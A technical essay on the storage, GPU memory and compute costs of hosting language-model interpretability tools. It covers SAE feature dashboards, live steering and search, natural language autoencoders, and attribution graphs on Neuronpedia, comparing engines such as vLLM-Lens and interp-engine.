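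The next table estimates the costs in dollars for the cat feature's SAE. The estimates are based on S3 storage at $0.023 per gigabyte per month and a GPU at $2 an hour, with three minutes for a run over the text and half an hour for the complete batch job.

| What to store | Size | Storage per month | Computing it again | Storing is cheaper with more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature's record, without its label | 67 KB | $0.0000015 | $0.10 | One read in 5,400 years |
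| All 16,384 records, without labels | 1.1 GB | $0.025 | $1 | One read in 3 years |
| All non-zero strengths | 1.5 GB | $0.035 | $0.10 | One read in 3 months |
| All strengths, including zeros | 103 GB | $2.40 | $0.10 | 24 reads a month |

The figure of 5,400 years overstates the case for storage, because one run over the text can serve many features. The second row is a fairer comparison. The SAE's records are worth keeping if somebody opens any one of them at least once every three years, or once every three months on the fast storage at $0.30. Users might open an unpopular SAE's records less often than every three months, in which case the host could move them out of the database and keep them available as files for two or three cents a month.

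The case for storing labels is even clearer. Relabelling this SAE would cost $14 to $93 at EleutherAI's rates, and its 16,384 labels, each a short phrase, fit in about a megabyte. Raw strengths are large and cheap to reproduce, so it makes some sense that Neuronpedia keeps the labels and discards most of the strengths. The same reasoning favours saving steering results, which are a few sentences long and take seconds of GPU time to produce.

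The rule compares only money and leaves out waiting time. Recomputing a dashboard on request might save the operator a tenth of a cent, but few visitors would wait three minutes for it. Deleted results can also be recomputed only if the model, the SAE and the sample text are still available.

There are useful options between storing every activation and storing none. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) measured both extremes on ResNet50, an image classification network. Storing all its activations for 10,000 images took 1.35 terabytes. With none stored, finding the images most similar to a given one took 121.6 seconds, of which running the network took 121.4. Three more sophisticated search methods were no faster, at 121.6 to 121.8 seconds, because they still had to run the network on every image, so saving time requires running it on fewer images.

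DeepEverest divides the images into groups for each neuron, from those that activate it most to those that activate it least. It stores each image's group and a little information about the group, but not the activations themselves. When someone asks which images activate a neuron most, the program runs the network on the group with the highest activations first. It stops when no image in the remaining groups could activate the neuron more than those it has found, so the answer is exact. This method took less than 20% of the space needed to store all the activations and answered individual questions up to 63 times faster than rerunning the network on every image.

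The same method could work for features. Suppose an operator divides 24,576 prompts into 64 equal groups according to how strongly they activate each feature. Recording a prompt's group takes six bits, compared with the usual 32 for its exact strength. A search for the feature's strongest prompts could then start with the top group of 384, which would cut the computing time from three minutes to about three seconds. The index would be most useful for questions nobody had prepared for, such as which prompts strongly activate both the cat feature and a feature for legal language. For the top examples of a single feature, it is simpler to store the answer.

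Operators can also avoid repeating work across jobs. *Nautilus* (Nakandala and Kumar, 2022) examines how engineers adapt existing networks to new tasks, training many versions while their data keeps growing. Its system removes redundant computation, which made choosing among the versions up to five times faster. Feature databases offer similar savings, because a single run of Gemma 2 2B over the sample text can supply activations for SAEs on all 26 layers.

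### Static publication

If visitors only need to read the records, the publisher can use a static site, which needs neither a GPU nor a database because the web server only sends files prepared in advance. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, where the company publishes much of its interpretability research, has static feature pages. The first ones covered the tiny model in Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, which, according to Goodfire, deliberately studied a network with one layer and 512 neurons. Later pages let outsiders read what activates features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they can't run themselves because Anthropic has never released its weights.

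Other groups publish in much the same way. Stanford NLP, a university research group, hosts a page for the concept of "numerical and structured data", with sample texts such as a math word problem. Action Atlas, a website for exploring features, offers a download of its prepared data, which includes page layouts, descriptions and the embeddings used to search by meaning. Anyone can run the site from these files without the SAE weights or the raw activations.

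Static hosting costs very little. One of Cloudflare's pricing examples has 100,000 files of 100 kilobytes each, about the size of a feature browser with 100,000 records. At ten million reads a day, it costs $104.40 a month, all for reads. A specialist research site is more likely to get ten thousand reads a day, which would fall within Cloudflare's free allowance. On S3, egress for ten million reads a day would cost about $2,700 a month at $0.09 per gigabyte, so the choice of provider matters more than the number of features.

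At the same prices, Neuronpedia's 60 million records would cost about $270 to upload to Cloudflare as separate files and $60 a month to store. Visitors could open any dashboard, but searching 50 million labels would be difficult because the browser would have to download a large index or send the query to a server. The site would also need a program to receive and save new labels and comments.

Static pages tend to last because they need little maintenance. A folder of them can sit untouched for years, and anyone with a copy can put it online elsewhere, though somebody still has to renew the web address and pay the small storage bill. A steering server depends on a GPU, a model, and several software libraries that change every few months, and it stops when nobody pays for it. Static pages can also lose content if they link to other services. For instance, Action Atlas's downloadable files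 don't include its videos, which stream from separate public storage. If that storage disappeared, every local copy would lose the videos.

Readers of a static page see only the examples the publisher chose. They can't steer the model or test their own sentences, for instance to see whether a "cat" feature also responds to lions. A publisher can prepare some steered replies in advance. Ten prompts at five strengths for each of 16,384 features make 819,200 replies, which at 48 tokens each would take up only about 160 megabytes. But the publisher would have to generate 39 million tokens, and readers would still need a running model to try any other prompt.

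## Running the model live for search and steering

Visitors who want to try their own text need the inference server. Neuronpedia's published client software for this server lists a dozen kinds of request, most of which are variations on testing a feature, searching for features, or steering.

### Testing one feature

Suppose a visitor types a 20-token sentence about lions into the box on the cat feature's dashboard. The server runs Gemma 2 2B on the sentence and takes each token's activation at layer 12. It then applies the same encoder formula as the batch job, but only for feature 11195. Besides the model, the server needs only the feature's 2,304 encoder weights, its constant and its threshold.

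Running the whole model on 20 tokens takes about 100 billion operations, and a server that stopped after layer 12 would need about half of that. Computing the feature itself takes 92,160 operations, less than a millionth of the full run.

Live tests are cheap enough to allow experiments that stored examples can't support. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) describes a feature that seemed to respond to words starting with z. He sent 427 such words from a Scrabble list through the testing API, and the feature was active on every one, a pattern that a dashboard with fifty examples could only have suggested.

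### Searching all features

A search runs the text through the model once and computes the strength of every feature in a set of SAEs. For Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of width 16,384 on each of its 26 layers, the encoders need about 2 billion operations per token, compared with 5.2 billion for the model. With wider SAEs, the encoders can need more operations than the model. For Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 features on each of its 42 layers, the encoders need 39 billion operations per token, compared with 18 billion for the model.

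The 20-token sentence produces 8.5 million strengths on the smaller model, nearly all of them zero, so the server shows only some of the features. By default, it ranks them by their highest strength on any one token. In Neuronpedia's example, a visitor searches with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, then selects the two words of the title. The top result becomes a feature that responds to "Great".

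Another version of the search lists the top features for each token separately. It covers one SAE at a time, so a visitor has to pick a layer first. Lin added filters because some features are active on almost everything and the marker at the start of a text can activate features so strongly that they dominate the results.

### Steering

The full form of Neuronpedia's default formula covers several features at once:

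*a*′ = *a* + *m*(*s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …)

Each feature has its own direction *d* and strength *s*, and the multiplier *m* applies to all the strengths. The sample request for Gemma 2 2B steers one feature at layer 20 with a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, so the server adds 154 × *d*.

The two other methods depend on how far the activation already points along the direction. If *u* is the direction scaled to length one, that amount is *a* · *u*. One method multiplies it by the strength and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

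*a*′ = *a* + (*s* − 1)(*a* · *u*)*u*

A strength of 0 removes the activation's component along the direction, and a strength of 1 changes nothing. The last method changes the activation only when *a* · *u* exceeds *s*, and then reduces *a* · *u* to *s*. All three methods take a few thousand operations per token, so the choice doesn't affect the bill.

Steering needs only one direction from the SAE, so visitors can also steer with their own vectors that didn't come from an SAE. A direction takes up about 5 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

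Generating the reply is the expensive part. Computing speed limits how fast a GPU can process a prompt, as Goodfire explains, but memory speed limits how fast it can generate text, because it has to read the weights from its memory again for each new token. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes a second needs 2.6 milliseconds to read Gemma 2 2B's 5.2 gigabytes of weights, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds at 100 trillion operations a second. A 48-token reply therefore takes at least an eighth of a second, and the GPU's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

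A server can generate the default and steered replies together in less than twice the time one would take, because it reads the weights once for each pair of tokens. On the same assumptions, the GPU could generate about fifty replies at once before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights.

The table compares the three requests for Gemma 2 2B, with a 20-token text and two replies of 48 tokens written together.

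| Request | Needed in GPU memory besides the model | Operations | Times the GPU reads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one feature | 5 kilobytes | 0.10 trillion | 1 |
| Search 26 SAEs | 2 gigabytes | 0.14 trillion | 1 |
| Steer with one feature | 5 kilobytes | 0.70 trillion | 48 |

The wait becomes noticeable on larger models. Llama 3.3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits. Split across two of the same GPUs, it takes 35 milliseconds per token, or 1.7 seconds for 48 tokens.

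When a host adds a model, steering can also arrive later than the other types of request. In Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, from November 2025, users could already test and search features for both models in the title, and steering came later. For Llama, the API accepted up to four prompts of 256 tokens per request.

### What has to fit in GPU memory

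The GPU memory a server needs is roughly

weights + SAEs + key-value cache + working space

At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3.3 70B take 140 gigabytes. An SAE has an encoder and a set of directions, each with one number per feature for every number in an activation. Activations in Gemma 2 9B are 3,584 numbers long, so an SAE with 131,072 features takes

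2 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.9 gigabytes

and a set for all 42 layers takes 79 gigabytes. The model itself takes only 18.

The key-value cache holds intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. In Llama 3.3 70B, each of the 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, or about 330 kilobytes per token across all layers. Visitors on the same server share the memory that holds the cache, and ten conversations of 1,000 tokens need as much of it as one of 10,000.

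The next table adds up the three main items in gigabytes, with room for 10,000 tokens. Neuronpedia's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B comes from Goodfire and covers only layer 50. Its feature count is assumed to be 65,536.

| | Gemma 2 2B, 26 SAEs of width 16,384 | Gemma 2 9B, 42 SAEs of width 131,072 | Llama 3.3 70B, one SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5.2 | 18 | 140 |
| SAEs | 3.9 | 79 | 2.1 |
| Key-value cache | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
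| Total | 10 | 100 | 145 |

Gemma 2 9B alone would fit on a good gaming card, but with its full set of wide SAEs it needs two 80-gigabyte GPUs, the same as a model almost eight times its size. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the cost of hosting a model for interpretability.

An operator could shrink the Gemma total by keeping only the encoders on the GPU, since search uses nothing else, and fetching individual directions from ordinary memory when somebody steers. The SAEs would then take 39 gigabytes of GPU memory, and one 80-gigabyte GPU would be enough. The operator could instead load SAEs for fewer layers. Neuronpedia covered five layers of the base model when it refreshed its labels for these SAEs in late 2025, and five SAEs take 9.4 gigabytes. Loading the SAEs at 32 bits, as the dashboard instructions do, would double the full set to 158 gigabytes.

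The problem with Llama is the size of its weights, which 8-bit storage would halve to 70 gigabytes. But the activations would then differ slightly from those the SAE was trained on, so someone would have to check that the features still behaved the same way.

Searches also need memory to hold the feature strengths. A 256-token text on the full Gemma set produces 1.4 billion strengths, which take up 2.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A server that processes one layer at a time and keeps only the top results needs 67 megabytes.

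Lin built a calculator for these sums into Neuronpedia's engine, interp-engine. After an operator selects a model and the hook points they need, the calculator finds the smallest suitable GPU and estimates how many requests that GPU can handle at once.

### One server per model

Each model needs its own inference server because a request can only use weights already in GPU memory, and each model has different weights. Even models that share SAEs need separate servers. For example, the sample settings in the setup guide on Ecosyste.ms load the 16,384-feature Gemma Scope SAEs with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so the base version needs another server.

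One GPU could in theory load whichever model the next visitor wanted, but at two gigabytes a second from disk, Llama 3.3 70B would take 70 seconds to load and Gemma 2 9B with its wide SAEs would take 48. *NNsight and NDIF* reports that the time to set up a model grows almost in proportion to its size, and that researchers avoid the wait by using a shared server where the model is already loaded. Neuronpedia's server doesn't restart automatically when developers change the code, because each restart reloads the model and all its SAEs.

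Small models can share a GPU if the operator divides up its memory. GPT-2 Small takes about a quarter of a gigabyte. But some fast serving programs make sharing awkward. At startup, vLLM, a widely used one, runs a trial pass, measures the remaining memory and calculates how much key-value cache will fit. The operator has to limit vLLM's memory use to leave room for a second model or for SAEs that load later.

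Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models live by June 2026, according to Lin and Chanin (2026), who asked readers of *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* which ones they cared about most. An idle server for one of those models can't process requests queued for another.

### Why fast engines hide activations

Researchers have usually run open models with Transformers, a library from Hugging Face that executes a model layer by layer in ordinary Python. They can attach a hook, a small function that the library calls at a chosen point, to read or change the activation there. This works on almost any model, but it is slow.

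vLLM and SGLang, the program that Goodfire modified for Kimi K2 Thinking, are much faster. Their job is to take in text and return text, so they normally discard each activation as soon as the next layer has used it. Goodfire's batch job had to untangle mixed requests and split prompts to get activations out. Steering makes the mixing more serious, because the server has to change activations as well. If it added the cat direction to a whole batch, everyone else's replies would turn towards cats too.

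*vLLM-Lens*, an open-source plug-in for vLLM, handles this by looking up where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch, then adding the vector only to those tokens. If the model is split across GPUs, every GPU has to apply the change, but only one has to save activations because the GPUs hold identical copies at that point.

CUDA graphs are a further obstacle. A CUDA graph is a recording of the GPU's work for one step, which vLLM makes at startup and replays for each new token. This saves the time Python would spend launching many small operations, but it also skips any Python hooks between them. Goodfire left out support for CUDA graphs because they help most during generation, and its batch job only processed existing text. A steering service would lose more speed without them because it spends most of its time generating.

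Goodfire later built steering on top of the same modified server and demonstrated it by turning features of Kimi K2 Thinking up or down while the model wrote out its reasoning.

### interp-engine and its alternatives

Neuronpedia's original inference server took its model definitions from TransformerLens, a research library designed for convenience. By January 2026 the site had moved gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B to nnsight (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). nnsight, a tool from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), lets researchers read and edit any internal value of a model with ordinary Python code, on their own machine or on NDIF's servers, which host large models for research.

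Lin released interp-engine in August 2026. It runs on vLLM by default and can read and change activations at 34 hook points, which have the same names in every model. According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Lin also compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other engines, and found errors in some of the other engines. Such checks matter to a feature database because a visitor may compare a feature's live strength with stored examples that different software computed months earlier.

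Lin measured interp-engine's throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash at more than 40 times that of the Transformers library. In a demonstration of the Jacobian Lens on the same model, interp-engine was about seven times as fast and produced the same outputs. The lens shows concepts that are present inside a model but missing from its text. In an example from Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a Qwen model answers a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens shows "spiders", a word that doesn't appear in the model's output.

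The two speed figures probably differ because throughput counts the tokens an engine produces for all its users together, while the demonstration timed one generation. An engine seven times faster for one visitor would need only another sixfold gain from serving many visitors at once to be 40 times faster overall.

The lens's own calculations could also explain some of the gap. Suppose they take equally long under both engines, and 14% as long as Transformers takes to generate the text. An engine that generates text 40 times faster would then finish the whole task only about seven times faster. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of running costs, found that the lens added almost no overhead during generation with a small dictionary, so this explanation would require the demonstration to have used a large one. For a public site, the throughput figure matters more when the server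 is busy, while the other figure matters more to someone steering when no one else is using it.

*vLLM-Lens* reports a more detailed comparison, based on generating 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, and saving one layer's activations for every token. *vLLM-Lens* was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight running on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without activation capture. These numbers somewhat favour *vLLM-Lens* because its developers ran the test on the computers they had used to tune it. A newer version of nnsight matched its speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

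In exchange for that speed, *vLLM-Lens* works only with the residual stream, which is enough for most SAEs but not for transcoders, which also need each MLP's input. IBM's *vLLM Hook* can read and change attention patterns as well as activations. Its fast mode saves only the last position in a prompt, so the delay doesn't grow with the prompt's length. This mode suits a safety check that needs one number per request, but not a feature search, which needs every token.

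vLLM has also added its own way to save activations from selected layers to files, which DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* calls a strong baseline. DMI, a research tool, captures more kinds of internal values, during both prompt processing and generation. Saving activations to files is useful for a batch job. A steering server also has to change them before the next layer runs.

According to Lin, the faster engine let Neuronpedia raise its request limits, host larger models and allow longer replies. It doesn't reduce the GPU memory that the weights and SAEs need, so an unused model occupies as many GPUs as before.

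### Reusing saved results

Neuronpedia saves both search results and steered replies. It estimates that each reload takes ten seconds, so saving a steered chat that 10,000 people open spares them a combined 28 hours of waiting.

That estimate dates from January 2025 or earlier, before interp-engine, so the wait is probably shorter now. Ten seconds is about 80 times the minimum time the GPU needs to read Gemma 2 2B's weights for a 48-token reply. Longer replies, larger models, slower software and queues could all have contributed to the difference.

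Saved results are little help to a visitor who is experimenting, because the server has to write a new steered reply whenever the strength slider moves, even from 38 to 39. The default reply can stay the same, since it doesn't depend on the slider and Neuronpedia lets visitors fix the random seed to reproduce an output. A host could save the default reply and generate only the steered one, which would halve the number of tokens the server writes while a visitor adjusts the slider.

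Saving results helps most with demonstrations. The steering page has ready-made examples that visitors can open with a click, and an operator can generate each example once, however many people view it. Other people can see a visitor's saved searches and chats only if the visitor shares the link.

### Natural language autoencoders

Steering and feature search add little computation to running the model itself, except with wide SAEs. Natural language autoencoders add much more computation because each one adds two trained language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these the verbalizer, which describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that text. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original tests the description, because the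 two should be similar if the text has captured what was in the activation.

Neuronpedia hosts a verbalizer and reconstructor pair for Gemma 3 27B and another for Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic trained both pairs, and each covers one layer of its model. To explain a visitor's text, the server first runs the original model to get the activations, so it needs memory for both the model and the verbalizer. If the verbalizer and reconstructor for Llama are each as large as Llama, all three take 420 gigabytes at 16 bits, which requires six 80-gigabyte GPUs. The SAE for Llama takes about 2 gigabytes.

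Neuronpedia has published 8-bit versions of both verbalizers, and using them would reduce the Llama total to 350 gigabytes. The reconstructor is needed only for scoring, so a host that showed descriptions without scores could leave it out and would need only 210 gigabytes.

Descriptions also require generating far more tokens than steering. One request to Neuronpedia's API can ask about up to 16 tokens, and Lin and Chanin note that the hosted verbalizers tend to write three paragraphs about each. At 150 tokens each, 16 descriptions come to 2,400 generated tokens, compared with 96 for the sample steering request. The server can write all 16 at the same time, but it must still read the verbalizer's weights 150 times. For Llama with 8-bit weights, this takes about five seconds on one GPU that reads 2 terabytes a second.

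The host can't prepare a verbalizer's descriptions in advance, as it does with dashboards. A batch job can describe an SAE's features once because the list is fixed. A verbalizer describes the activation at one token of one text, and a new text produces new activations.

Lin and Chanin report an experiment by Francesco Zaffino, who converted SAE features from one model into another model's activations and used the second model's verbalizer to explain them. If this proved reliable, a host might eventually spread the cost of one verbalizer across several models, though it would still have to run each original model to obtain activations from visitors' texts.

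Smaller autoencoders would cut costs sooner. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three models of that size would take 9 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Neuronpedia found the autoencoder's descriptions surprisingly workable for simple concepts, but couldn't get it to reproduce more complex findings, such as a model planning ahead in a poem.

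## Generating attribution graphs on request

Generating an attribution graph, like steering, requires a live model. Steering uses only forward passes, but a graph also requires thousands of backward passes. Neuronpedia introduced graph generation with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote as fellows at Anthropic.

### From a prompt to a table of influences

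The Dallas prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", has 11 tokens, including the marker at the start. The graph server runs Gemma 2 2B on it and records the MLP's input and output in each of the 26 layers. Each layer's transcoder then computes which of its features are active, and their combined directions replace the MLP's output. Transcoders don't reproduce that output exactly, so the program adds an error term at every layer and token equal to the difference. With these error terms included, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as Gemma on this prompt.

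The program also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors Gemma uses to rescale its activations. Features then affect each other in simple proportion, so doubling a feature's strength doubles its direct effect on the input to every later feature. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, the direct influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

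*f*ₛ × (*d*ₛ · *J* *e*ₜ)

Here *f*ₛ is the strength of *s*, *d*ₛ is the direction it adds to the activations, and *e*ₜ is the list of encoder weights that *t* applies to them. The matrix *J* describes how the frozen attention layers carry information from *s* to *t*.

The program starts from *e*ₜ and works backwards through the model, much as training software does, without needing to write out *J*. One backward pass gives the influence of every earlier feature on *t*. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an older method that switched off one feature at a time and reran the model. That method also took one run per feature, but each run measured only the feature's total effect on the answer.

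The first backward passes start from the output. circuit-tracer uses the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. A program can then rank the features by their influence on those tokens and trace the most influential ones first.

The sample request in Neuronpedia's guide to the graph server allows up to 5,000 feature nodes and processes 48 at a time. That takes up to 105 batches of backward passes, plus one for the output tokens. The defaults in circuit-tracer's documentation are 7,500 features in batches of 256, which takes up to 30 batches. Larger batches use the GPU more efficiently but need more memory, because the server must hold intermediate results for 256 copies of the prompt instead of 48.

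### How the cost grows

A backward pass to the activations takes at most about two operations per parameter for each token, so the Dallas graph needs up to

2 × 2.6 billion × 11 tokens × 5,000 features ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations

That is about 400 times as many operations as the sample steering request needs, and about 1/56 of the number Gemma needs to process the whole text sample for a set of dashboards. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish in three seconds. The only published run time is similar. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) told visitors to expect a graph "a few seconds" after clicking the button.

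The estimate is too high in one respect, because the backward passes skip the MLPs, which hold many of the model's parameters. But it leaves out the time to load transcoders from disk, and GPUs rarely reach full speed on small batches, so a graph could take longer than estimated. Neuronpedia has since moved circuit tracing to interp-engine, so current times may differ. The next table applies the same formula to longer prompts and larger models.

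| Model | 11 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |

Without the limit of 5,000 features, tracing time would grow with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more active features, each feature needs its own backward pass, and each pass covers more tokens. Suppose each transcoder has 82 features active per token, like the cat feature's SAE. The Dallas prompt then has about 23,000 active features, and a 64-token prompt has about 136,000. Tracing all of them on Gemma 2 2B would take 13 seconds for the Dallas prompt and seven and a half minutes for the 64-token prompt.

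Memory is another reason for the limit. A table with a four-byte number for every pair of 136,000 features would take 74 gigabytes, while one for 5,000 features would take 100 megabytes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs fit poorly in memory and the remaining features are unlikely to matter. With a fixed limit, though, the program traces a smaller share of the active features as the prompt gets longer. In this example, the share falls from 21% to under 4%.

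Researchers often need more than one graph. A single graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare graphs for many sums to learn how it adds numbers in general. Even Anthropic evaluated its graphs on only 260 prompts in *Circuit Tracing* because generating them was expensive.

### Pruning

The table of influences is far too large to read, so the program next removes the parts that contribute little to the output. *Circuit Tracing* mentions graphs with millions of links even for short prompts.

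It ignores the sign of each influence and scales the influences on each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose features for Texas supply 60% of the input to the answer "Austin", and features for Dallas supply half of the input to the Texas features. Dallas then accounts for 30% of the answer by way of Texas, in addition to any direct link. If *A* is the table of scaled influences, the program counts paths of every length by calculating

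*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. For 5,000 nodes this takes about 250 billion operations, a thousandth of the estimate for the backward passes.

The program then keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of total influence, and trims the links in a similar way. Neuronpedia's sample request keeps links that account for 85% of the influence, while circuit-tracer's default is 98%. With Anthropic's settings, pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.

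Pruning comes after the backward passes, so it makes the file smaller without saving GPU time. The saved file can include each node's influence, which lets the browser hide more nodes later without requesting a new graph from the server. But to see nodes that the server removed, a visitor has to generate the graph again.

### Transcoders on every layer

Generating an attribution graph requires a transcoder for every MLP in the model, because a missing transcoder would hide part of the computation. A server that tests SAE features can load SAEs for just one or two layers.

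Cross-layer transcoders are much larger than ordinary transcoders with the same number of features, because each feature has a separate output direction for every layer it writes to. For Gemma 2 2B, they have 13.5 times as many weights for these directions.

The table gives sizes in gigabytes, at 16 bits per number, for three sets of transcoders that circuit-tracer supports for this model. The widest set has 98,304 features per layer.

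| Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | Features | Encoders | Directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Cross-layer | 426,000 | 2.0 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| Cross-layer, wide | 2.5 million | 11.8 | 159 | 171 |

The wide set is 33 times the size of the model and wouldn't fit on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. circuit-tracer avoids the problem by leaving the directions on disk and loading them only as needed. This works because a prompt uses few of them. *Circuit Tracing* reports about a hundred active features per token for Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. At that rate, the Dallas prompt would have about 1,100 active features, and their directions would take up about 70 megabytes.

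Encoders are harder to leave on disk, because the program has to apply all of them to find which features are active. It can still load them one layer at a time, and circuit-tracer has an option to keep them off the GPU as well. Its documentation gives the example of a set of transcoders for Gemma 3 27B with 262,144 features per layer. That model has 62 layers and activations 5,376 numbers long, so the encoders alone would take 175 gigabytes.

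Hanna and colleagues report that when the directions are kept on disk, the model and its transcoders together need about as much GPU memory as the model alone. They recommend at least 15 gigabytes for tracing Gemma 2 2B, the amount Google's free Colab service provides, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. More memory usually makes tracing faster, because the program can use larger batches and load less from disk. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, or 28 gigabytes of weights.

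The version of circuit-tracer they describe also requires the whole model to fit on one GPU. Gemma 3 27B, with 54 gigabytes of weights, fits on an 80-gigabyte card. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't, so Neuronpedia could offer steering for it on several GPUs but couldn't use this version to make graphs.

The advantages of cross-layer transcoders can justify their size. Similar features often appear in many layers, and with ordinary transcoders each copy becomes a separate node. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cross-layer transcoder can represent them all as one feature, which makes graphs smaller. In August 2025, Neuronpedia published a joint report by researchers from five organisations, who found that cross-layer transcoders generally imitated GPT-2 better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. A cheaper design that shares weights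 between layers did about as well as the full version once the researchers added a direct linear connection.

Someone also has to train the transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The same amount of computation could generate 1.3 million graphs of the Dallas prompt. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, the estimate is 3,844 hours. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

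### Labels from the stored dashboards

The graph server identifies a feature only by numbers. In one saved graph of the Dallas prompt, a node near the output is feature 5943 of layer 21, active on the last token. Its dashboard label is "cities", and the person who annotated the graph put it in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". Six other features, from layers 4 to 20, make up a group called "Texas".

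The feature labels in an attribution graph depend on work that Neuronpedia did before anyone typed the prompt. The graph file identifies the set of dashboards that its features belong to. When a visitor points at a node, the page fetches the feature's label and activation examples from the same database that the ordinary dashboards use. Without them, the visitor would see only numbered nodes and would have to run a large text sample through the model to find out what each one responds to.

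A pruned graph contains perhaps a few hundred features, but the next prompt could activate any of the 425,984 in Gemma's ordinary transcoders, so the host needs dashboards for all of them. Generating these in a batch job would take 13 hours at the half-hour minimum per layer. The wide cross-layer transcoder needs six times as many records. *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, by Hanna and Piotrowski, has dashboards on Neuronpedia for a set of that width.

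Graphs also led Neuronpedia to change how it writes labels. Many features in later layers matter because of the token they predict, but the older labelling method relied mostly on the tokens that activated them. That method labelled feature 5943 as a mix of locations, political words and code. Lin's new method also gives the labelling model the output tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. It changed another feature's label from "citation numbers" to "say 8".

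Lin ran the new labelling method on layers 16 to 25, which have 163,840 features. At EleutherAI's rates for a different method, labelling that many features would cost about $140 or $930, depending on the model. The new labels are short, which helps when a page shows hundreds of them at once.

Researchers can upload graphs they have made with their own software, but the features in those graphs also need labels. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives two options. Researchers can point the graph to a set of dashboards on Neuronpedia, uploading their own if necessary, or they can host a file for each feature themselves. If their server later goes offline, the graph will still load, but without the feature details.

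### Graph files

The graph server outputs a text file listing the prompt, settings, nodes and links. Neuronpedia's sample request, for the prompt "1 2", returns about 2 megabytes, and some files exceed 100 megabytes. By comparison, the average feature record is 67 kilobytes.

Links probably take up most of the space in a graph file. Each link contains two node names and a weight, which take about 75 bytes, so a 2-megabyte file can hold about 27,000 links and a 100-megabyte file about 1.3 million. The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes, so about 1,600 densely connected nodes could fill the larger file.

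The graph server uploads files straight to Amazon's S3 storage, because passing files this large through the web application would tie it up. The web application gives the server a temporary address that permits the upload, and visitors can later open the graph from the stored file.

Neuronpedia keeps the files so that people can share graphs by link. Each graph a visitor generates therefore adds permanently to the storage bill, unlike reading a dashboard. The added cost is small so far. At S3's prices, storing the first 7,000 graphs would cost $16 a month if each took up 100 megabytes (700 gigabytes in total), or 32 cents a month if each took up 2 megabytes.

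Sending large graphs costs more than storing them. Each view of an uncompressed 100-megabyte file costs about 0.9 cents in egress, roughly the price of 17 seconds on a $2-an-hour GPU. Each additional view of a large graph may therefore cost the host as much as generating it did. Compression would greatly reduce this cost, because the same node names appear many times in the file.

Deleting old graphs and regenerating them on demand would save little. By the storage rule used earlier, a 2-megabyte graph is worth keeping if someone opens it at least once every three years, and a 100-megabyte graph if someone opens it at least once every four months. A regenerated graph could also differ slightly if the software had changed, and a visitor's saved groups might refer to nodes missing from it.

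### Which models have graphs

Anthropic announced the service on 29 May 2025. Gemma 2 2B was the first model, largely because Google DeepMind had already trained transcoders for all its layers as part of Gemma Scope. By 13 June, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, or about 330 a day. The total had passed 7,000 by early August, so the rate over those eight weeks was closer to 40 a day. At five seconds per graph, the first 5,000 would have taken about seven hours of GPU time.

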